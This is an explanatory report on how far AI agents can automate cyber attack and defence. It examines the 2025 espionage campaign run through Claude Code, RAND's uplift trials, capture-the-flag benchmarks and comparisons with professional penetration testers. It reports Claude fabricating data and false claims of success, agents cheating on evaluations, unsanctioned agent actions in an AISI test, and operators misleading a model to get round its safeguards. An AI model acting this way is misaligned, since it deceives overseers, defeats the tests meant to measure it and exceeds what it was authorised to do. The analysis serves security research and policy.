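# How far AI systems can carry out cyber attacks and cyber defence without human direction

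## What automating a cyber operation involves

A cyber operation is an organised effort to break into computer systems or to keep intruders out of them. For decades, people on both sides did the thinking and used software for the repetitive parts. AI models with access to tools have begun to take on some of that thinking. They search networks for weak points and write code to exploit them, and for defenders they find flaws in software and write the fixes. How much they can do without human direction varies greatly by task, and the quality of the model is only one of the reasons.

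### The stages of attack and defence

An attack on a network usually goes through several stages, which security specialists call the attack chain. The attacker chooses a target and gathers information about it, gets in through a weak point, and then moves from the first machine to others that hold something of value. Only then does the attacker steal the data or do the damage intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes much the same sequence and includes a stage that outsiders tend to forget, in which the attacker keeps access long enough to use it.

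Attackers often enter a system through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that they can use. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes it. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is a zero-day, and no patch exists for it when attacks begin. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that many operations succeed with just stolen or leaked login details, which leave no software flaw to patch.

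Defenders look for vulnerabilities in their own systems and patch them before anyone attacks. They also watch running systems for signs of an intruder and sort the real alarms from the false ones. When they find an intruder, they respond, perhaps by cutting a machine off from the network, and then work out what happened. Finding vulnerabilities is the same work for attackers and defenders, since whoever finds one can write an exploit or a patch.

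Research on AI has covered these stages unevenly. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorted papers by stage and found 52 on finding vulnerabilities and 50 on exploiting them, but only 13 on going further once inside, 3 on taking data out and 2 on keeping access. On the defensive side, 27 covered detection, 19 repair and 6 response. The survey explains that research concentrates where results give quick feedback, though it also mentions ethical worries about building autonomous malware and the difficulty models have in staying unnoticed for long. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so the small number of papers on the late stages does not prove that agents fail there.

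### Agents and degrees of automation

Automation has a long history in security. Scanners compare systems with lists of known flaws, and "playbooks" run a fixed response when a particular alarm goes off. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes traditional tools as passive instruments of their human operators, with mostly predictable output.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal without needing a prompt for each one. It works in a loop: the model takes in the task, makes a plan, picks an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and adjusts. Ordinary software called the scaffold supplies the model with memory and tools and controls when the loop continues or stops. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) compares an agent with an older web scanner, which flags whatever matches a known pattern.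 An agent can pick out a part of the site that looks promising, write its own test for it and interpret the result.

People can give an AI system more or less authority. At the low end, the AI only answers questions and a person does the work. With more authority, the AI acts by itself for long stretches while a person approves the key decisions. At the high end, a person supplies a goal and the AI does everything else.

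Researchers divide this range in different ways, and the same level number can mean different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists scales based on how well the agent performs tasks, on the agent's role towards its user, and on the user's role towards the agent. Shahriar and colleagues use "Level 3" for an agent that plans and acts from end to end with little or no human involvement, while Mayoral-Vilches, who adapted a scale for self-driving cars, uses it for a semi-automated system that still needs people for unusual cases.

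Sources also use the word "autonomous" differently. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its model Claude. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, call it the first documented autonomous cyber attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it semi-autonomous because people stepped in at critical points, and stated in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. The two works largely agree on what happened but differ on how much human involvement the word allows. Mayoral-Vilches would allow none, because he considers anyone who can veto an action a working part of the system, even if the review comes later. Under the division above, the campaign counts as AI acting while people approve key decisions.

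A system's authority to act is also different from its ability. The same model can be used in an adviser or in an agent that acts alone, and the only difference may be whether a person has to approve its actions. Shahriar and colleagues found that 39 of 47 offensive systems (83%) had the authority to run from end to end, compared with 5 of 35 defensive ones (14%). They attribute the gap largely to deliberate choice. An attacking agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, can break things without consequence, while a defending agent that disconnects the wrong machine may halt a hospital or a factory. The 83% therefore describes how researchers designed their systems, not how often those systems succeed against real networks.

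When defenders remove the approval step, authority shifts from human authorisation to system design, according to *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*. The people who set the agent's limits in advance have, in effect, already made the decision.

### Verification

Verification means checking that an AI system's reports are true and that its output works. This can take anywhere from a second to a week. In a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which finding a hidden string proves success, a simple script can check the string. A working exploit is nearly as easy to confirm, because someone can test it on a copy of the software.

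A claimed vulnerability takes effort to check, because someone has to decide whether an attacker could really reach the faulty code and how much harm would follow. XBOW is an AI system for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. It reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Its makers described it as needing no human input, but Mayoral-Vilches notes that their security team reviewed its roughly 1,060 findings before submission. The makers had also built automatic checks for particular kinds of flaw, which weeded out some false alarms, but judging how serious each finding was remained mostly manual as of mid-2025. The makers said they reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, so the review is evidence about the platform's rules as well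 as the reliability of XBOW's output.

Repairs are even harder to check. A patch has to remove the flaw and leave everything else working, and a test suite covers only what its writers thought of. Shahriar and colleagues describe an evaluation that ran the original exploit against each patched program and revealed major weaknesses in models that had looked good on shallower measures. In another experiment, researchers gave repair agents misleading problem descriptions, and the agents produced patches that passed the tests but added serious security flaws. Only a reader who understands the code is likely to catch such a patch. An agent's report that a network contains no intruder is perhaps the hardest to check, since a network with a well-hidden intruder can look the same as a clean one.

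Checking an AI agent's reports takes up the time that automation was supposed to save. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the agent regularly reported access it did not have, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular. The human operators had to come back and test whether the login details worked, which slowed them down.

### What keeps people involved

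Unreliable output is the most familiar constraint. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists typical failures of agents in long operations: issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of what they have done, and getting stuck on simple errors until a person helps. Small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose an attack needs ten steps, an agent gets each one right nine times in ten, and one mistake ends the attempt. The agent will finish about 35% of the time. With five independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 88% of the time.

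How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the target. An unmonitored server may allow any number, but monitoring on a defended network may expose the intruder after the first mistake. Dotterrer and colleagues therefore separate capability, which an agent shows by succeeding at least once, from reliability, which it needs when it gets only one attempt. Test scores that count the best of several attempts measure capability, and give little indication of how an agent would perform against an actively defended target.

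Attackers also need the skill to check a model's output. CSIS observes that less skilled attackers often cannot recognise a model's mistakes. It cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced groups are likely to gain most from AI. These groups know enough to test and correct the results, but previously lacked the staff to work quickly. If that is right, the uplift from AI (how much more a person achieves with it than without it) depends on what the person already knows. Better models could weaken this link by making fewer mistakes that need an expert to spot.

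The remaining constraint is access to strong models. Some developers restrict access by releasing a model or its cyber abilities only to approved users. They can also detect and block customers who misuse their services. Neither measure works for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can use these models offline.

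People may still do part of a cyber operation for different reasons, which can be hard to tell apart from outside and call for different remedies. The agent may be unable to do the task, or may need more attempts, computing or expert checking than the result is worth. A law, a platform's rules or a developer's safeguards may prohibit or block it. Even when the agent is capable, affordable and permitted, the people in charge may not trust it enough to let it act alone.

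Assessments of what AI systems cannot do can go out of date within months. Irregular found that leading models scored near zero on expert-level attack challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late autumn, as Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reported. Trust in AI agents changes more slowly. Dotterrer and colleagues describe a cycle in which organisations that do not trust agents put off using them, so nobody gains the experience needed to write sensible rules. Greater ability does not necessarily produce more trust, either. In a 2026 cyber test, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations, according to the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Attackers have less reason to hesitate, since the damage their agents do harms others.

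### Tests, incident reports and official assessments

In tests, researchers know what happened and can repeat a task with a different model to compare results. But a test may overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data, or if it could read source code that a real attacker would not have. Most tests also examine single skills and leave out the full attack chain. Tests can also understate ability, because an agent may fail at an obstacle that a human partner would quickly clear. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, for some models, outside researchers reportedly used a better scaffold to get more out of them than tests before release had shown. AISI tests models with some safety filters switched off. This is the right way to learn what a model can do, but the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would get from it.

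Incident reports describe real victims and real defences, but the cases they cover are not a representative sample. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share posing medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They included only accounts on which they had enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, while more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. Showing that AI caused an increase in attacks is even harder, because a rise in incidents could come from greater use of AI, better detection or something unrelated.

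Official assessments can draw on evidence that nobody else has. For *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) combined industry, academic and public sources with classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. The NCSC gives its conclusions as graded probabilities. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), for example, it judges AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. Such phrases are judgements about the future, which readers can easily mistake for measurements.

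These judgements also become outdated quickly. In 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before the end of 2027. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials expected a surge, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of vulnerabilities being discovered. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September, all of them through familiar weaknesses. The two accounts are compatible, since attackers can use AI more often without using the newly found flaws. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to a test in which two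 models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026).

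## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 shows how much of a real operation an agent could carry out at that time, and where its operators still had to step in. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) and from what the company's staff later told Congress and reporters.

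### The operation

The operators, whom Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number. Most of the attempts failed, though some early coverage, including CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, treated all 30 organisations as breached.

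The group had built a framework around Claude Code, a product that lets the model write and run programs. The framework divided the operation into tasks, assigned them to several instances of Claude and tracked the results. The operators misled the model about the purpose of the work. When an intrusion succeeded, Claude mapped the victim's network, gathered login details and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. It also kept written records so that one operator could take over from another.

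Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, testified about the case on 17 December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. An automatic system raised the alarm, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days they banned accounts and warned the affected organisations as they found them.

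Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham gave three grounds: technical evidence from the network the operators used to reach Claude, a list of targets that matched known Chinese interests, and activity that followed the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Working hours are weak evidence, since anyone can imitate them. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the rest is.

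### What the 80 to 90% estimate measures

Anthropic's full report estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign's "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of an intrusion, and attributed the remaining 10 to 20% of "total effort" to people. Anthropic's online summary gave the 80 to 90% figure as a share of the whole campaign. Graham described it as a share of tasks in his written testimony, and as a share of the work that had previously required humans in his spoken remarks. These quantities could differ a good deal. An agent that sends thousands of routine requests might account for nearly all the actions in an operation but much less of the work that an expert would find hard.

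Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person typing commands. On 14 November, the company corrected an error in its online summary about the speed of the requests. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen material instead of writing explanations for someone to read. These patterns are good evidence that nobody directed each step, but they are not enough to calculate a percentage, and Anthropic published neither a count of tasks nor a method for weighing them.

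Two worked examples in the full report give a rough check on Anthropic's estimate that people contributed 10 to 20% of the effort. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. The operator's share of the time was therefore between about 1% and 14%. That is mostly below Anthropic's estimate, so Anthropic must have counted something besides these minutes.

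It probably does not count the building of the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and said took a lot of human work. The group had to build it only once and could then reuse it against every later target. An estimate of the work needed to start such a campaign should therefore include building the framework, but this matters much less when estimating the work needed to attack one more organisation.

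The estimate may also count work done by older software as work done by AI. Claude relied mainly on freely available security tools, many of which already ran with little supervision. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but objected that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway. She also asked how often people had stepped in and how reliable the output had been. Anthropic's published figures do not include this information.

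Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. Klein gave CyberScoop a similar figure. One manager for ten workers is close to a 90% share for the AI, so this may be the same judgement in another form, not separate evidence. The team estimate is still more useful to a defender because it describes how much more one skilled operator could attempt with AI.

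People made the most consequential decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from gathering information to breaking in. They authorised the use of stolen login details to reach further systems, and separately approved access to particularly sensitive ones. At the end they decided which data to take and keep. Anthropic's summary gives a total of perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Klein accordingly described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

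Measuring human involvement by share of effort understates the importance of these decisions, because approving an attack on a foreign government takes only a few minutes. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, compares the decisions to management, since the operators accepted risks and set priorities while Claude did the hands-on work. The 80 to 90% figure is plausible as Claude's share of that hands-on work, but it is a poor measure of how close the group came to operating without people.

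### False reports of success

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Graham added that Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed. Anthropic did not publish an error rate for Claude's reports.

The operators could not tell from Claude's reports which claims were true. A false claim about login details reads just like a true one, and the next stage of the attack depends on those details. The operators therefore had to check everything Claude claimed. The amount of checking depends more on the number of claims than on the number of errors, so a model that makes half as many mistakes saves its operators little checking unless they also learn which of its claims they can trust.

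Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this checking limited the operation's effectiveness, and Irregular judged that it slowed the campaign. Neither said how long the delay was. Anthropic's two examples suggest that the delay may have been modest. If each of the 30 targets had needed one review of each kind, the operators would have spent between 3.5 and 15 hours on reviews, and the real figure would be lower because most targets never reached data theft. This estimate may leave out checks that the operators made by hand, outside Claude. Without a record of those checks, the claim that verification seriously held the group back is reasonable but unproven.

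### How much of the checking software could do

Anthropic called the false reports an obstacle to fully autonomous cyber attacks. How much they hinder such attacks depends on whether a person has to find the errors.

Ordinary software can check whether a system accepts a set of login details. Exploits are similarly easy to test, and the group's framework already tested them automatically. Claude also tested stolen login details, but false claims about them still reached the operators. Anthropic does not explain how. The model may have misread some results or reported details it had never tested. Either way, these errors look like a weakness of this framework and a poor reason to expect that attackers will always need people to check such claims.

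A claim to have found something important is harder to check. A search can show that a document is already public, but finding nothing does not prove that it is secret. Even a real secret may be useless to an intelligence service that already has it or does not care about the subject. Judging its usefulness requires knowing what the service wants, which its staff may never have written down.

A second AI model could review the first one's findings, but it may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent reports 100 findings, of which 40 are false, and the reviewer passes all the true ones. If the reviewer catches nine in ten of the false findings, 4 remain among the 64 that reach the operator. If it is a copy of the same model and catches only half, 20 remain among 80, so a quarter are still false. Neither reviewer would catch what the agent overlooked, such as a valuable file that Claude never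 mentioned. Anthropic reported overstated findings but no omissions, which it may have had no way to notice.

The false reports were an obstacle in 2025, but automatic checks could have removed part of it without a better model. Those checks would not have settled the decisions about risk. Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required" a human operator at several points, because the models asked for approval before going on. Klein described the same pauses as part of the workflow, in which Claude sent back its list of findings and waited for a person to review it before starting the next step. The pauses do not show that the agent would have failed without approval. The group may have wanted a person to decide because a clumsy attack on a foreign government can have diplomatic consequences, however accurate the model is.

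Later cases fit this reading but do not prove it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

### What a mistake costs the attacker

Uren argues that an agent that occasionally blunders still benefits criminals, and state groups that steal commercial secrets widely, because they can lose one promising victim and still have many others. An intelligence service that wants the secrets of one well-protected person cannot replace that target, so Uren expects it to prefer a single careful operation.

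Suppose, for illustration, that a team can either attack three organisations carefully, with a 50% chance of getting into each, or use an error-prone AI agent to attack 30, with a 10% chance for each. The agent would get into three organisations on average, compared with 1.5 for careful work. But if the team needs to get into one particular organisation, careful work is five times as likely to succeed. On this reasoning, Uren expected countries with broad hacking programmes and a high tolerance for risk, such as China and North Korea, to adopt AI-run campaigns first, and Western agencies to use AI mainly as an aide.

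GTG-1002's results suit the first kind of attacker. A handful of intrusions from about 30 attempts is a low success rate, but it may be a good result for a few operators. This depends on a failure against one target not affecting the others. A false claim that wastes ten minutes doesn't affect them, but a failed attack can alert a victim who then warns others.

The volume of work made individual errors tolerable, but it also helped to expose the operation. Anthropic reports that the sustained activity eventually triggered its alarm, and the company then banned the accounts behind the whole campaign.

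### Doubts about the evidence and the novelty

Several security researchers complained that they could not verify Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems. A researcher who writes as djnn made the same objection and asked what information the attackers had taken and who was at risk. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasted the report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity's report, about another group that the company believed was using AI, included indicators of compromise.

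Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations with which it had agreements. This answers the charge that the company left defenders without help, but only for those organisations, and it does not let independent researchers test the company's account. Anthropic later changed its practice. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company's September 2026 report included indicators of compromise, but still no overall figures on the scale of misuse.

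Anthropic's record also gave critics reason for caution. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's head of information security, had written that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan showed that the model had apparently invented both the vulnerability and the fix in the published example. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. The episode does not bear directly on GTG-1002, but it shows Anthropic's own staff accepting the kind of false success that they later reported in the spies' use of Claude.

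Beaumont argued that the attackers had used off-the-shelf methods that defenders could already detect. Anthropic largely agreed about the methods, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Uren replied to the sceptics that the innovation was in the framework. He thought the campaign looked more like a research project on how to use AI than a regular intelligence operation, and one would expect such a project to use ordinary tools. Uren seems right up to a point, because familiar methods become a different problem when one operator can apply them to many organisations at once. However, Anthropic's evidence for that gain is its own estimate of the ten-person team.

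Security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get so much better results from these models than everyone else, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The published facts partly resolve his doubt, since most of the intrusions failed and the model often misreported its work. The attackers' experience may have been more like that of other users than readers would infer from the headline percentage.

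Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Daniel Card, a British security professional, called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful, and Meta had released open-weight models of its own. These commercial interests are a reason to want more evidence, but they do not show that the events were invented.

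The choice of Claude also puzzled people. The researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese operators would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a state group would more likely build something in-house, and suggested that the attackers wanted Washington to notice them. Graham thought they probably chose Claude for its ability to write code and act as an agent. He also described considerable efforts to conceal the operation, which makes it less likely that the attackers wanted to be noticed. Saade's theory remains possible, but nobody has produced direct evidence for it.

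### What an AI provider can see

An AI provider can see part of an attack in unusual detail: what the operators asked the model to do, what data they sent, and how and when the model replied. This is how Anthropic could describe the pace of the work and Claude's false reports. A victim's records would show activity on the network, but perhaps not that a model was directing it.

Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, not operators planning among themselves, testing login details by hand or using another company's model. It found signs that the group had passed lasting access to other teams after getting the intelligence it wanted, so the operation may have continued against some victims without Anthropic seeing it.

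These gaps affect the 80 to 90% estimate, because calculating AI's share of the work requires knowing how much work there was in total. The estimate is too high if people did a lot outside Claude, and it may be too low if the group also used other models. Anthropic's remark that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the most advanced AI models is also an inference, since its records cover only its own models.

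Even within those records, an attack can be hard to recognise. Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, points out that each request in this campaign could pass for ordinary security work, and that the intrusion was visible only from the sequence of requests. It adds that if an operation were spread over several providers, each would see only part of it. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI developers after the campaign. Such sharing helps with this problem, but one developer has to notice something first.

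Investigators on the victim's side have to infer the use of AI from an attacker's behaviour. In the case that The Stack used for comparison, Volexity did so from the tempo and variety of the campaigns and from the attackers' "nonsensical decisions". It warned that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of a language model. Such mistakes will become a weaker clue as models make fewer of them.

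## RAND's two tests of how much skill is needed

The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign could build their own framework and check Claude's output, so their results are a poor guide to what an unskilled person could do with the same model. RAND, an American research institute, asked unskilled people to carry out a set of simulated attacks, and later gave the same tasks to an AI agent. The people mostly failed, even with AI advice, while the agent solved every task.

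### People with chatbots

RAND's first study measured uplift. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers mostly use the word for abilities that could do harm, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain from AI. A randomised trial estimates uplift by assigning people at random to work with or without AI and comparing the two groups.

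Britain's AISI commissioned the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half had access to AI. Participants had up to eight hours for capture-the-flag tasks arranged in three attack chains, which covered network operations, weaknesses in operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two versions of Claude, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so the model gave advice or code and the person did the rest.

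Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimates of AI's effect were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them.

That does not show that AI made no difference. A task that almost everybody fails cannot reveal much uplift, because a participant who gets much further with AI but does not finish still counts as a failure. The groups were also small. Suppose 40 novices tried the easiest chain with AI and 40 without, and 38% and 20% finished it. The difference is 18 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 37, so the data would be compatible with no effect or a very large one.

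Partial progress is a more sensitive measure. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, and they suggest that AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, another study of novices, 38 people made 101 attempts at eight small tasks, and those who had AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. Both results suggest that chatbots helped beginners get started but seldom helped them complete a whole attack.

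Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they cover only people who finished. AI may have changed who finished. If it helped some slower participants finish who would otherwise have given up, the figures understate the time it saved.

Safeguards reduced the benefit as well. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what an ordinary customer could get from these models, which may be less than the models could do.

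If real, the larger gain for novices would mean that AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts. A three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggests the opposite. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that AI agents greatly increased the output of experienced teams and did much less for weaker ones. In the contest, 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. Unlike RAND's participants, these teams were not randomly assigned, so the teams with agents may have differed in other ways.

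### An agent on the same tasks

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, repeated the challenges with Claude Code, the product that the espionage group had used. They ran it with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total.

The researchers gave it simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. After that, a person had little to do except step in when a process hung. Noticing that a program has stopped making progress takes some skill, but it is ordinary computer skill, and a chatbot can teach much of it. Sperisen and colleagues make the same point about installing Claude Code, which some non-technical people may find daunting.

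Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They infer this from running the agent themselves, and did not compare novices with and without it. The inference is strong for these tasks. In the first study, novices almost never completed the harder chains in eight hours. If novices can run the agent as well as the researchers did, their success rate on those chains would rise by close to 100 percentage points.

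Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. The time and cost figures for that run are therefore too low for an attack on an untouched system. The researchers conclude that an agent may be able to build on an earlier break-in that the victim has only partly cleaned up. Such an attack would also be harder to attribute, since two intruders' traces would be mixed together.

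RAND's result was soon no longer limited to Anthropic's products. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's set of 70 short cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Opus 4.6 was then about four months old. A novice may need more computing equipment or technical help to run an open-weight model, but its developer cannot cut off access by banning an account.

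### What changed between the studies

At least three things changed between the two studies. The second study used newer models. These ran as agents that could run commands and read the results, while the chatbots in the first study depended on a person to do this. The human role also changed, from participants solving the problem with a chatbot's help to researchers supervising the agents. Because all of this changed together, it is impossible to tell from the two results how much each change contributed.

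Better models are certainly part of the explanation. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete half of the offensive tasks that take human experts about three hours, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported. Lyptus also estimated that the length of tasks models can complete at that success rate has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On that trend, the best models of August 2025 would have managed tasks of roughly an hour and a half. RAND's harder chains may take an expert between an hour and a half and three hours, but the study does not give those times.

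Other evidence also suggests that the older models could have done much more as agents. In April 2025, months before GPT-5 came out, five of eight teams of AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges in a Hack The Box contest, according to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, working as an agent without human help, solved 45.9% of the tasks in Cybench, a standard set of capture-the-flag problems. The tasks in both cases differed from RAND's and may have been easier. Still, these scores make it unlikely that the models of 2025 lacked the knowledge for all of RAND's harder chains. Some of the failures probably happened because novices had to describe the situation correctly to the chatbot, carry out its advice and recognise what had gone wrong.

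Two cheap experiments would help separate the effect of newer models from the effect of letting a model act as an agent. Researchers could run GPT-5 as an agent on RAND's tasks, and they could give a new group of novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot only. A third experiment, with novices running the agent themselves, would test RAND's conclusion directly. If newer models made most of the difference, developers could respond by limiting the strongest ones. If the ability to act mattered more, software that turns an older model into an agent could give novices much of the same help.

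### What a hidden string can prove

The designers of a capture-the-flag task do much of the attacker's work in advance by choosing the target and making sure it contains a weakness. An agent can keep trying until it finds the flag, and its operator needs no expertise to see that it has succeeded, whereas the spies had to check Claude's claims.

Even a correct flag shows only that the agent obtained the string, so someone still has to check the record to learn whether it used the intended attack. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

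In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were generally very good when they had a specific task, but became less effective and more expensive with less direction. The ten laboratory challenges were modelled on real, high-value vulnerabilities.

A test with a single flag also doesn't show how much an agent misses. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used three deliberately vulnerable applications in which experts had listed 108 vulnerabilities. One application, taken from a capture-the-flag collection, had one flag but 20 listed vulnerabilities, so an agent could pass the original test and miss most of them. Conde and colleagues tried nine combinations of agent software and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none found every listed vulnerability in a single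 run. Repeating the test three times nearly doubled the share found by one combination, but for another, false reports increased faster than true ones.

How much this matters depends on who is using the agent. A professional tester has to find as many weaknesses as possible without wasting the client's time on false ones. An intruder may need only one way in, so a capture-the-flag task is closer to an intruder's work than to a tester's.

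Sperisen and colleagues therefore have good reason to expect novices to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Unskilled attackers used to need ready-made malicious code from better programmers, but Claude Code can now write it on demand. Their evidence is weaker on whether novices, once inside a system, can decide what is worth taking and avoid discovery. Attacks by low-skilled people in 2026 are a more direct test.

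### Agents and professional testers

Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with ten professional penetration testers on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They published the study in December 2025 and presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2026. They tested six existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, which uses one AI model to direct others and checks findings before submitting them. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers scored each valid finding by its severity and the skill needed to find and exploit it.

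The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall, with 95.2 points against 111.4 for the best professional. Nine of its 11 reports (82%) were valid, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports. The other version, which used only GPT-5, also submitted 11 reports, of which 55% were valid. It beat half of the professionals and cost about $18 an hour, compared with $59 for the better version and about $60 for a professional.

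The software around the model mattered far more here than on capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in a simpler research agent. On Cybench, a capture-the-flag benchmark, it did about equally well in ARTEMIS and in the simpler agent. Capture-the-flag scores would not have revealed the gap, because small, self-contained tasks do little to test an agent's ability to keep track of a large network.

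ARTEMIS's errors resembled those in the espionage campaign. It reported logging in to systems that had sent it back to the login page. It also tended to report a minor flaw and move on when a serious one was close by. Lin and colleagues picked four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave it hints of varying detail. It found each of them at least once. This suggests that it could carry out the attacks but often did not look in the right place without guidance, which an experienced operator can supply but a novice cannot.

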